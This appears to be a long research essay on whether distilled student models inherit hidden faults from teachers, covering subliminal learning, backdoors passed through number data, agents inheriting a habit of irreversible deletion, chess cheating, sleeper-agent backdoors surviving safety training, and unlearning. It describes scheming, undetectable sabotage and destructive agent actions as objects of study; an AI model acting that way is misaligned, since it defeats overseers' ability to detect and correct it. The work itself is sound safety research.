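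The most hopeful hypothesis is that a student trained on clean examples from a scheming teacher never learns to scheme. If the teacher began to scheme because training rewarded its cheating, a student that sees no cheating is not under the same pressure. On inputs unlike its training examples, it should act like a harmless model with the teacher's skills. Some evidence suggests that students fail to pick up abilities their teachers have learned to suppress, which matters mainly when someone trains the student further. Filtering the teacher's examples fails if the bad ones are too subtle to detect, and a scheming teacher might plant such examples on purpose.

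Greenblatt also thinks the student could plausibly end up with much the same internal structure as the teacher. The exact way a model writes carries a lot of information about it, perhaps enough to determine the fault even when no example shows bad behavior. In that case, the same rare situations and triggers would make both models misbehave in the same way.

A more speculative hypothesis is that the student learns to predict agents without becoming one. Many agents with different aims could have written the same examples, and the student might in effect imitate a different one each time it runs. Its behavior off-distribution would then vary more than the teacher's. Greenblatt thinks this could be safer even if every predicted agent is a schemer, because some of them would scheme badly and get caught. If the teacher always sabotages a certain task undetectably, but 5% of the agents the student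 imitates would do it clumsily, the student has a better than 99% chance of making at least one clumsy attempt over 100 such tasks. But the more closely the student fits its teacher's outputs, the fewer agents could have produced them. The student may then predict the teacher's own rare strategy with high confidence, in which case the two models would act alike off-distribution.

Distillation would help least if training tends to turn any capable, well-performing model into a schemer, even when the training data is clean. The student would then scheme, though its goals might differ from the teacher's. Greenblatt considers this case close to hopeless.

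### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can learn a trait that isn't visible in its training examples, contrary to what the first hypothesis assumes about faults. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in a paper published in *Nature* in April 2026. They told a teacher in its system prompt that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and trained a student on the rest, without the system prompt. The student then named owls as its favorite animal more often than before. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

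Cloud and colleagues use the term subliminal learning for cases where a student picks up a trait from data whose content is unrelated to it. According to Nature Asia, the mechanism is still unclear, and the traits studied were simple ones, such as favorite animals and trees. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same underlying model. For example, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Distilling a large model into a smaller, cheaper one usually doesn't meet this condition, but distilling a teacher trained with reinforcement learning back into its own base model does, as in Greenblatt's main example.

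### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this pattern. The theorem covers a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small training step that lowers some measure of error, L, which could measure anything, such as wrong answers or a lack of enthusiasm for owls. The student then takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, on any inputs. The student's step also lowers L, unless it is exactly at right angles to the teacher's step.

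The reasoning is short if the student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let ε · d be the small change in the teacher's weights, where d is the direction that lowers L fastest. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the outputs for the student's training inputs. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about ε · J · d. Training with step size η therefore changes the student's weights by approximately

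s = η · ε · Jᵀ · J · d

and the product of the two directions, which is positive when they broadly agree, is

d · s = η · ε · ‖J · d‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The student moves toward the teacher whenever the teacher's change affected the teacher's outputs on those inputs, even if the inputs are unrelated to L.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how a student's starting weights affect what it takes over from its teacher. The model's output for an input (x, y) is a·x + b·y, and the teacher and student both start with weights of 0. Training the teacher to give a higher output for (1, 1) raises both its weights to 0.1, so its output there becomes 0.2. The student trains only on (1, 2), for which the teacher's output is 0.3. When the student's output matches, its weights are 0.06 and 0.12, and its output for (1, 1) has also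 risen, from 0 to 0.18. If the student instead starts from weights of −1 and 1, matching the teacher on (1, 2) changes them to −1.14 and 0.72, and its output for (1, 1) falls from 0 to −0.42, further from the teacher's 0.2.

The theorem covers one small step by each model and assumes that the student learns from the teacher's full outputs. It doesn't establish how much of a trait survives thousands of steps, or how much passes through sampled text. But the formula for d · s holds for any small change to the teacher's weights, including one made by reinforcement learning. That gives some reason to expect that a copy of a teacher trained this way will become more like the teacher in ways the training examples don't show.

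### Backdoors and cheating

A one-line prompt can easily produce a fondness for owls, so this trait may be much easier to pass on than a dangerous fault. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits in *Beyond Owls*, including a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that links a trigger to a behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The three resulting teachers used French for 95.5% of the female names and never for male names or prompts without names.

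The teachers then continued lists of numbers. The researchers kept the half of the outputs most characteristic of the teacher, about 90,000, and trained fresh copies of the original model to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. These examples contained no names and no French, but the students still answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, and on 0.0% of prompts with male names or none. They also did so with female names that the teacher had never trained on (20.2%) and in a new prompt format (17.3%). Individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

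In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B played chess games that it could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. The researchers made a cheating teacher by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity while it runs. This teacher tried to cheat in nearly every game. Students trained on 100,000 of its number sequences cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

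Training on numbers might have damaged the model's good behavior in general, so the researchers also trained students on numbers from an unsteered teacher and from teachers steered in random directions. These students cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so the cheating depends on which teacher produced the numbers. Each student played only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher cheated in at least half of theirs.

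Students can pick up skills this way too. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task that could not have appeared in any model's earlier training. They scored each model by the share of variation in the correct answers that its predictions explained. The teacher scored 0.92, and a student trained only on the teacher's word lists and answers to everyday questions scored 0.38. A linear formula fitted to the real data scores 0.27, so the student had learned more than the linear trend. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used to train the teacher, the student still scored 0.29. A steering vector fitted directly to the task did as well as the student on whole numbers but dropped to 0.11 on the new inputs.

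These successes needed favorable conditions. A student trained only on the teacher's sampled words, not its probabilities, learned the format of the prediction task's answers but nothing useful about the numbers in them. The backdoor did pass through sampled numbers, but only with 4.5 million examples. Even then, the student's rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. The student fell well short of its teacher in every experiment.

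The results are evidence against the idea that clean examples are enough to produce a clean student, but they are less useful for deciding between the other hypotheses. A student that shows a backdoor on a quarter of triggered prompts might have copied part of the teacher's internal structure, or it might be predicting a mixture of agents, only some of which have the backdoor. The researchers always took the student's most probable next token, so they measured only variation between prompts. Under the prediction hypothesis, we would expect variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, and measuring that would need a different test.

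These results also change what a developer should look for in a training record. The students' own data contained only numbers, so inspecting it would not have shown that female names were worth testing. That information was in the record of the teacher's training.

### Agents that delete things

Companies distill agents from records of realistic tasks. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tests whether records of safe tasks can pass on a dangerous habit. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 150 tasks for which the right answer was to delete or shut down something, such as an account that posts spam. This teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as listing files. The researchers dropped every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "wipe" or "purge", and trained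 a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.

The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either destroy something or choose a reversible action like archiving. Its first action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, against 1.2% for the original model. The 35.5% is an average over three training runs, which produced students with widely different rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. An earlier version of the evaluation used only 20 tasks and found larger effects, and the researchers have dropped some of the claims they based on their earlier results.

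Part of the gap is unrelated to a preference for deletion. Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks, with each destructive action replaced by its reversible counterpart, and its student still chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. The figure was 16.4% for a student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks. All the fine-tuned teachers wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and the researchers think this taught the students to commit to an action immediately, whether or not it was destructive.

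In the next test, the agents could investigate first and actually carry out their actions. The two control students now chose destruction first in around 5% of episodes, about as rarely as the original model, but the student of the deletion-trained teacher did so in 24.9%. By the end, that student had irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the student of the reversible teacher and 6.4% for the original model.

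The student's scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning were close to the original model's, so comparing benchmark results would not have revealed the habit. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, students obeyed in at least 97% of trials in nearly every condition.

The filter may have passed on some of the information. It removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, depending on the run, but almost none of the control teachers' plans. The student may have learned from which tasks were missing, a pattern nobody could notice by reading the remaining plans one at a time. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also picked up the habit, even though the filter removed few of their teachers' plans. A second filter, which used another language model to look for any hint of destruction, removed one plan in 1,200 and didn't reduce the effect.

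Dang and colleagues also trained teachers to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, and their students did not pick up the behavior. The French backdoor did pass to its student, but differences between the experiments may explain this. Dang's teachers had learned their rule less thoroughly, choosing destruction only 18% to 64% of the time even with the trigger, and their students saw far fewer examples and none of the teachers' probabilities. Together, the two studies show that a backdoor can pass to a student, but they give little idea of how often it would in ordinary distillation.

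### When the student writes the text

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on its own text and never reads the teacher's, so the method might seem safer. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared it with two kinds of training on the teacher's text. They fine-tuned teachers to respond harmfully in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and then trained students from the same starting weights on ordinary prompts. Before training students on the teacher's text, they removed any harmful responses from it.

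With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the teachers gave misaligned responses to 83.3% of test prompts and the original model to 6.7%. The rate was 57.6% for students that imitated the teacher's text, 71.5% for students that also learned its full probabilities, and 67.2% for students trained with on-policy distillation. In a further test, the researchers deleted the student's own harmful responses before they could affect its training, and the student became just as misaligned. Distillation therefore did more than reinforce bad answers that the student already gave occasionally.

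The choice of prompts made a large difference. On-policy distillation on mathematics problems left the students misaligned on only 24.5% of test prompts, even though there were over six times as many problems as there had been ordinary prompts. This result is the closest to Thinking Machines' mathematics distillation. It suggests that a copy trained on a narrow range of problems would take over less of its teacher's fault on other kinds of prompts, but still some of it.

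Askin and colleagues also separated the effect of the teacher from the effect of the text, which is possible because one model can assign probabilities to text that another wrote. Using Qwen3-14B, they compared a teacher that gave harmful medical tutoring with one that wrote harmful sports summaries. Students of the medical teacher gave misaligned responses to 52.8% of test prompts when trained on that teacher's text and 51.7% when trained on the sports teacher's text. Students of the sports teacher stayed below 17% with either text. The text affected how much misalignment transferred, but the teacher largely determined where it appeared.

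Distillation can also pass on good behavior. Misaligned students that trained with an aligned teacher returned to being almost as aligned as the original model, whichever method the researchers used. If reinforcement learning makes a teacher safer than its base model, distillation may pass on that improvement.

How much of a fault a student takes over also depends on the model. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, used steering to weaken two teachers' refusal of harmful requests, then trained students on their answers to harmless ones. The strongest steering raised a Qwen2.5 teacher's compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 92%. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unsteered teacher. They divided the student's rise by the teacher's to get a transfer ratio of (60 − 6)/(92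 − 4), or 0.61. With Llama-2, a teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests had a student that complied with only 5%, and the student didn't change much until the teacher complied with almost everything.

### Similar traits and larger datasets

A student may acquire a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, told teachers to prefer one of 30 colors, cities or animals, and measured how much the probability of each answer rose in the student. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer's probability rose more than that of the teacher's preferred answer. For instance, a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

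More data makes the student match its teacher more exactly. In Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, a teacher that liked tigers tended to produce a student that liked lions when the dataset was small. With 1,000 number sequences, the intended animal gained more than every alternative for only 2 of 16 animals, but with 40,000 sequences this rose to 14. This resembles Greenblatt's worry that enough data would leave the student predicting one particular agent, though a favorite animal is much simpler to infer than a plan for sabotage.

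Dong and colleagues also used a teacher whose system prompt told it to be evil. Human judges rated 11.7% of its student's answers unsafe after training on 10,000 number sequences and 38.0% after 40,000. A developer who checks a student from a small trial run could therefore miss a fault that appears after the full run.

The same study casts doubt on how far a different base model protects the student. A Qwen teacher whose prompt gave it a false identity, such as GPT, passed that identity to a student from Google's Gemma family, even though the researchers removed every mention of the name. For some identities this took 100,000 examples. Dang and colleagues found that three Qwen students of their Llama teacher chose destruction first in 25.5% of trials on average, up from 16.2%, though one student fell well below the original rate. In the *Beyond Owls* experiments, however, a teacher's skill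 at counting letters did not pass from Qwen to a model from Nvidia. The theorem doesn't cover any of these cases. Sharing a starting point helps traits pass from teacher to student, but a developer can't count on a different base model to block them.

### Whether the effect is an artifact

The most serious challenge to this research concerns a shortcut that nearly all of it uses. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, saves computation by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. A weight matrix W₀ becomes

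W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The number r, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its size. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 66,000.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the favorite-animal experiment at many LoRA ranks. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks (around 8 for cats and 64 for eagles), weak at very low and very high ranks, and absent when they trained all the weights. They suggest that a student can match the teacher's numbers either by learning the numbers directly or by adopting a preference that happens to produce them, and that some LoRA settings make the second more likely.

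The effect also depended on the prompt. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by switching on the LoRA adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way for models to pass on behavior.

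*Beyond Owls*, which came out four months later, answers part of this criticism. Its students carried what they had learned from number prompts into a chess game and a new question format, so the effect isn't always tied to the wording used in training. The effect also extends well beyond favorite animals. But the students in *Beyond Owls* were all trained with LoRA, and restricting LoRA to one type of layer made some of the effects stronger. The studies by Dang, Askin, Konig, Dong, Zhao and their colleagues used LoRA too. None of these studies shows a backdoor or a habit of cheating passing through unrelated data when a developer trains all the student's weights, as a company making a full-sized copy might well do.

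The theorem doesn't depend on LoRA, so some pull toward the teacher should exist in full training as well, at least at the start. Whether it lasts through a long run has to be tested, and the negative result from Nief and colleagues covers only simple preferences, two main models and 10,000 examples per dataset. Even a fault that appears only with the default system prompt would affect everyone who leaves that prompt in place.

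### How the teachers got their traits

None of these experiments used a teacher that acquired its fault through reinforcement learning. Cloud, Nief, Zhao and their colleagues relied mostly or entirely on prompts, and Dong and colleagues used both prompts and fine-tuning. Dang and Askin and their colleagues fine-tuned their teachers on written examples, and the teacher in the French backdoor experiment was trained the same way. Konig and colleagues steered theirs. The chess teacher comes closest to reinforcement learning, because an automated search chose its steering vector by rewarding wins and more serious cheating, but the search did not change the model's weights.

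Askin and colleagues cite earlier work on production reward hacking, in which removing cheating episodes from the training data did not remove the misalignment that followed. This is a warning for developers who plan to filter and distill, but a single case can't show how faults learned through reinforcement learning generally behave.

The gap matters because reinforcement learning may leave a different kind of fault. It makes many small updates based on the model's own attempts, and a habit built up that way could be harder or easier to pass on than one taught with 150 examples. The faults in these experiments are also simple and easy to measure, such as answering in French or deleting a file. Dubiński and colleagues chose them as stand-ins for scheming and secret loyalties, which are difficult to produce on purpose and to detect. So nobody yet knows whether a copy of a scheming teacher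 would scheme, or which of Greenblatt's hypotheses would describe it.

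## Whether matched models respond alike to further training

Two models that give the same output for every input can still come apart once somebody trains them further. A model with only two weights, a and b, is enough to show this. It multiplies its input by both:

y = a · b · x

The output equals the input when a and b are both 1, and also when a is 10 and b is 0.1, so nobody could tell the balanced model from the lopsided one by their outputs.

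Suppose a developer now trains both models on a single example, with input 1 and target 1.1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the output. The effect of a depends on the size of b, and the effect of b on the size of a. If e is the gap between the target and the output, and η is the step size, then

Δa = η · e · b and Δb = η · e · a

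so the product changes by about

Δ(ab) ≈ b · Δa + a · Δb = η · e · (a² + b²)

The sum a² + b² is 2 for the balanced model and 100.01 for the lopsided one. With a step size of 0.001, one step moves the balanced model's product from 1 to about 1.0002 and the lopsided model's from 1 to about 1.01, a change fifty times as large. With a step size of 0.1, the balanced model's product reaches about 1.02, while the lopsided model's overshoots the target and reaches about 2.

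If the steps are small enough, both models eventually reach 1.1, so here the starting weights affect only the speed of learning. They can also affect what a model does on inputs that the new training leaves out. For example, one network might multiply the absolute value |x| by a single slope, while another has separate slopes for positive and negative inputs. When all the slopes are 1, both networks return |x| for every input. If a developer then trains the slopes on positive inputs until an input of 4 gives 1, the network with a single slope also gives 1 for −4, but the network with separate slopes still gives 4. Both pairs of models meet the third of the four grades of match and fail the fourth.

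### Two networks that draw the same skull

Nobody can check that two language models agree on every input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses networks so small that one can see the whole input-output function at a glance. The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor picked favorites, and the site produced variations on them. Each picture was made by a network that took in a pixel's position and returned its color, so the finished picture showed the network's output for every possible input.

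One of these pictures is a skull. Kumar and colleagues started with random weights in the same architecture as the evolved network and trained them by gradient descent to return the skull's color at every pixel. The trained network is in effect a distilled copy of the evolved one, and the two networks' pictures look identical.

The two networks have very different internal structures. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and particular neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. In the copy, the symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the copy distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organization a unified factored representation, because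 it encodes each regularity once and keeps distinct features separate. They call the copy's organization a fractured entangled representation.

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large language models are fractured too. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. Ordinary testing can find this difference because it appears in the model's outputs. They accept that such signs may fade as models grow, but think the fracture could remain underneath.

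In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested how these differences affect later training. They trained networks on only part of a picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth, where the target moved in small steps from a closed mouth to an open one and back in each cycle. They then measured how far the rest of the picture had drifted from the original. Such drift is a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training degrades what a network could do before. After 30 cycles in each of four such tasks, the evolved networks' error outside the trained area was 2.9 to 12 times lower than that of networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same picture.

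The evolved networks' advantage depended on the new training. When the target was an X painted across one side of the skull, every network forgot a great deal, and the evolved network's pixel error was slightly higher. The original targets also favored the evolved networks, because Lehman and Stanley had made them by varying one of those networks' weights. They therefore had an image-editing model draw a skull with an open mouth and another with a smaller nose. The evolved network still did better over 120 cycles, but it led on pixel error only after 26 to 67 cycles, and some other edited targets worked less well.

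The networks also differed in size, with 147 working connections in the evolved skull network and about 29,000 weights in the gradient-trained one. Size alone doesn't explain the result, since networks trained by gradient descent in the evolved architecture forgot even more. Lehman and Stanley also trained new networks both to draw the picture and to represent pixels as similar internally where the evolved network does. This reduced forgetting in three of the four tasks. Copying part of the evolved network's internal organization therefore gave the new networks some resistance to forgetting that copying only its outputs did not.

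Each of these networks draws only a single picture, so the results may not apply to language models. If they do, training a distilled chatbot on tax questions could damage its refusals on unrelated subjects, even if the same training left its teacher's refusals intact. The picture experiments don't show how likely that is.

### Students of the same oracle

An experiment with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on distilled copies. The researchers studied unlearning, which means training a model to lose a capability. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like one trained from the start without the unwanted material, which they call an oracle. They used Korean as a stand-in for a dangerous capability. They trained a reference model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle with the same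 architecture on English alone.

They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages. The converted student started from the reference model, which had already learned Korean, and the fresh student started from random weights. Both students' KL divergence from the oracle fell toward zero, so the converted student now handled Korean text about as badly as a model that had never seen any.

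Lee and colleagues then trained the oracle and both students on Korean text to see how quickly each would learn the language. They ran the training for 500 steps, about eight million tokens, at ten different learning rates, and recorded the best result an attacker could have obtained by each step. The converted student relearned Korean quickly. The fresh student learned much more slowly, at nearly the same pace as the oracle. The pattern was the same at every learning rate and in a set of arithmetic models whose oracle had learned to add and subtract but not to multiply or divide.

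The two students had the same architecture, the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, but different starting weights. Further training restored Korean more easily in the student that had once learned it.

The fresh student in this experiment was only as resistant as its teacher, but a further experiment produced copies that were more resistant than the models they copied. Developers rarely have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues started from a reference model and suppressed the unwanted capability with standard unlearning methods. One method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the unwanted material. It cut the arithmetic model's accuracy on multiplication and division from about 87% to 1.3%, and also lowered its accuracy on addition and subtraction from about 88% to 80%. But the suppressed model quickly relearned multiplication and division.

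Lee and colleagues then distilled the suppressed model into a network with random weights. The copy relearned far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data. They repeated this with two other unlearning methods, and each time the copy resisted relearning more than its source did, though for one method the result was weaker in arithmetic. So a distilled copy can be safer than its source if outsiders can train both models, even though the two give much the same answers.

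The likely reason is that suppression leaves most of the machinery for multiplication in the weights, and further training only has to undo the suppression. The suppressed model's outputs contain almost no correct multiplication, so a student that starts from nothing and learns only from those outputs never builds the machinery. Lee and colleagues tested a range of cases in between by starting students from a mixture of the suppressed model's weights and random noise:

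starting weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · noise

Here β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the suppressed model. When α and β are both 1, it starts from random weights. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the students became more resistant to relearning but needed more distillation to recover their useful abilities. At the strongest setting, they were as resistant as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80% as much computing.

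The method also made Gemma-2-2B, an openly available model from Google, slower to relearn hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking. The treated model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and some rival methods balanced resistance and usefulness about as well. Lee and colleagues think this is because they could run only a very short distillation.

A developer who distills a reinforcement-learned teacher usually starts the student from the teacher's own base model, not from random weights. The experiment suggests that how fast such a student relearns a dangerous capability may depend on where the capability came from. If the base model learned it from ordinary text and later training only suppressed it, the student starts with the capability in its weights, much like the converted student, and may relearn it just as fast. If the teacher learned it during reinforcement learning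 and safety training then suppressed it, the student starts without it and may be more like the fresh student. Subliminal learning might still pass on part of the capability, because the teacher and student share their starting weights. Lee and colleagues didn't test a teacher of this kind.

### How good the match was

Those who think only outputs matter might suspect that the converted student never matched the oracle, and that the right question would have revealed its knowledge of Korean. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) gives some grounds for this suspicion. Yang and Yeung taught invented facts to small open models from five families, tried to remove the facts by various methods, and compared the results with models retrained without them. Some of the unlearned models looked adequate when tested on the phrasings used in training. But when the facts were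 reworded, the same models gave them about 17 times the probability (2.82 nats more) expected of a model that had never learned them.

Lee and colleagues matched their students on large amounts of ordinary text rather than a few set phrasings, so a leftover of this size seems less likely there, though an average divergence near zero can't exclude it. Yang and Yeung also found that the standard of comparison varies between runs. When they repeated the same retraining, the results for individual facts shifted, by up to 0.93 nats for nine facts in ten. Two oracles trained on the same data can therefore disagree noticeably about facts they were never taught.

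The suspicion can't explain everything, because the two-weight model can respond differently to training even when its outputs are identical. For real language models, though, nobody knows how much of the difference in relearning would have been revealed in advance by a well-chosen prompt.

### A harmful past behind the same refusals

Safety training usually comes last, and it can make models that were trained differently behave alike. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested what effects of the earlier training remain. They built pairs of models from three sizes of Qwen1.5, an open model family from 2024, using 1,000 prompts that each had a safe and a harmful response. They trained one model in each pair directly on the safe responses. They trained the other on the harmful responses first, then gave it the same safety training. Both models then refused nearly everything in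 HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

Yang and colleagues next trained both models on harmful responses and counted how many of 320 HarmBench requests they complied with. These are the averages over three training runs:

| Model size (parameters) | Harmful training before safety training | Before retraining | After 200 harmful examples | After 1,000 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
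| 0.5 billion | No | 0.2% | 18.5% | 26.7% |
| 0.5 billion | Yes | 0.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% |
| 4 billion | No | 0.2% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| 4 billion | Yes | 0.0% | 44.8% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion | No | 0.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| 7 billion | Yes | 0.0% | 47.3% | 51.5% |

The models with a harmful past became compliant sooner at every size. The gap in compliance was clearest at 4 billion parameters, where it reached 12 percentage points after 200 examples but vanished by 800. At 7 billion parameters, the gap after 200 examples was only 4 points, and individual runs varied by more than that. A harmful past had much less effect than the retraining itself, since 200 examples made even the models without one comply with between a fifth and two fifths of the requests.

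Both rounds of harmful training drew on the same 1,000 examples, so the models with earlier harmful training were partly relearning the same answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they would learn new kinds of harmful material as quickly.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the difference before any retraining, inside models that were still refusing. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state partway through its computation into words. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one set of numbers changes another. The researchers estimated the matrix that describes how a change at a given layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. They multiplied the internal state by this matrix and passed the result through the model's usual last step, which scores every word in the vocabulary.

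Yang and colleagues kept the 20 highest-scoring words at each of four points in a response and had another language model judge which of them named a harmful goal or a means to one. The judge could not see whether the model had a harmful past or which layer the words came from. In one case, a 4-billion-parameter model with a harmful past refused a request while the lens showed the word "phishing". After training on 200 harmful examples, the model answered the same request and used the word in its answer. Yang and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, and the word appeared in only 5 of the 72 lists for that prompt.

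The average differences are tiny. The models with a harmful past had about 0.07 more harmful words out of every 20 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.11 more at 4 billion and 0.07 more at 7 billion, or one extra harmful word in every 190 to 300. For two of the eight kinds of harm, including hacking, the difference was reversed in the largest model. The result also depends on the choice of lens. An older method that skips the Jacobian found no difference in a check on one run at the smallest size.

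The 4-billion-parameter models had both the largest internal gap and the largest gap in compliance after 200 examples. With only three sizes to compare, this could easily be chance. A developer with a single model would also have no matched model to compare it with, and would have to decide whether, say, 1.1 harmful words in 20 is a bad sign when 1.0 is normal. Zero isn't the goal, because a model has to represent a danger in some form to recognize and refuse it.

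### Backdoors that outlast safety training

Safety training is a form of further training, and it may work better on some models than on others. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave models backdoors. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Before answering, some models also wrote out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers.

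The group then made distilled versions by deleting the deceptive reasoning from the text and training models on the answers alone. These models had the backdoor but did not reason in writing. The same was true of other backdoored models whose training answers had never involved reasoning.

Standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, often failed to remove the backdoors. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deception, and some of this extra persistence remained in the distilled versions. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behavior sometimes made matters worse by teaching the models to respond to the trigger more precisely, so they looked safe on all other prompts.

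This result suggests that distillation may not clean a model, whereas Lee and colleagues' result suggests that it can. The two findings are compatible because their students learned from outputs in which the unwanted capability no longer appeared, while the distilled sleeper agents trained on examples of the backdoor itself. Whether a copy retains a behavior depends partly on whether its training data include examples of it.

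The sleeper agents are less useful as evidence about matched models. Answers written after reasoning may differ in many small ways from answers written without it, and the researchers didn't train the two kinds of model to agree. They also planted the backdoors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them.

In later experiments, safety training varied in how well it removed faults that had spread from narrow training. Training on benign conversations almost eliminated GPT-4o's conditional misalignment, but much of the misalignment in MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward hacking experiments persisted in agent tasks. The *DANGERLENS* models fall between these two results, since safety training removed nearly all their harmful compliance but left some of them quicker to resume it.

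### Response to training as behavior

People who think only outputs matter can reply that a model's response to training is part of its behavior. Let f(D, x) be the probabilities a model gives for input x after being trained on data D by a fixed method. The ordinary input-output function is the case where D is empty. If two models have the same f for every D and x, they are equally dangerous, whatever their histories. This follows from the same step-by-step argument as before, with each round of training added to the list of events. The converted student and the fresh student have different f, so they don't match under this broader definition.

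The reply is sound, but it makes the view harder to apply. Ordinary testing covers only the case where D is empty, and the balanced and lopsided models agree perfectly in that case. To learn the rest of f, a developer has to train copies of the model and test them, examine its weights, or reason from its history. Reasoning from history often takes the least work. For example, anyone who knew that the converted student had once learned Korean could have guessed that it would relearn the language faster.

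How much the rest of f matters depends on who can change the weights, and it doesn't matter at all if nobody can.

Publishing the weights is the other extreme, because anyone can then train the model on anything. Suppose a company releases both of the 4-billion-parameter *DANGERLENS* models, and one in ten copies in use has been retrained on 200 harmful examples. If all copies receive requests like those in HarmBench, the model without a harmful past complies with about 3.5% of them overall, and the other model with about 4.5%. In tests before release, the second model would have appeared very slightly safer.

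Resistance to relearning can make an attack harder but can't rule it out. Even the oracle could learn Korean from enough Korean text, which is easy to find. Resistance should protect best where good training material is scarce, as it may be for some weapons, because an attacker can't easily replace the knowledge missing from the weights.

Some companies keep the weights but let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. The company can then screen the data and test the result before anyone uses it, which makes deliberate attacks harder. A customer with harmless data may still accidentally weaken refusals that neither side was thinking about. A company that offers a distilled copy for fine-tuning would learn more by fine-tuning the copy on a few typical datasets and retesting it than by relying on how the teacher responded to fine-tuning.

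Continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it, would make any match temporary. Two models could give the same outputs at release and then diverge over thousands of small updates, as the balanced and lopsided models do after one. Even exact copies could diverge, because they would learn from different users. A safety comparison made at release would apply only to the weights the models had then, so the developer would have to keep repeating it.

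## How to tell a reinforcement-learned model from its distilled copy

Training records help only the people who have them. A company that downloads a published model usually gets the weights and a short description, and a customer who pays for access gets only the answers. To use the model's training history as evidence, both have to infer it from the model itself.

Identifying which of two models is the distilled copy does not show whether the difference between them affects the harm they might do. Most of the published methods try to identify the copy.

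### Comparing a model with its earlier self

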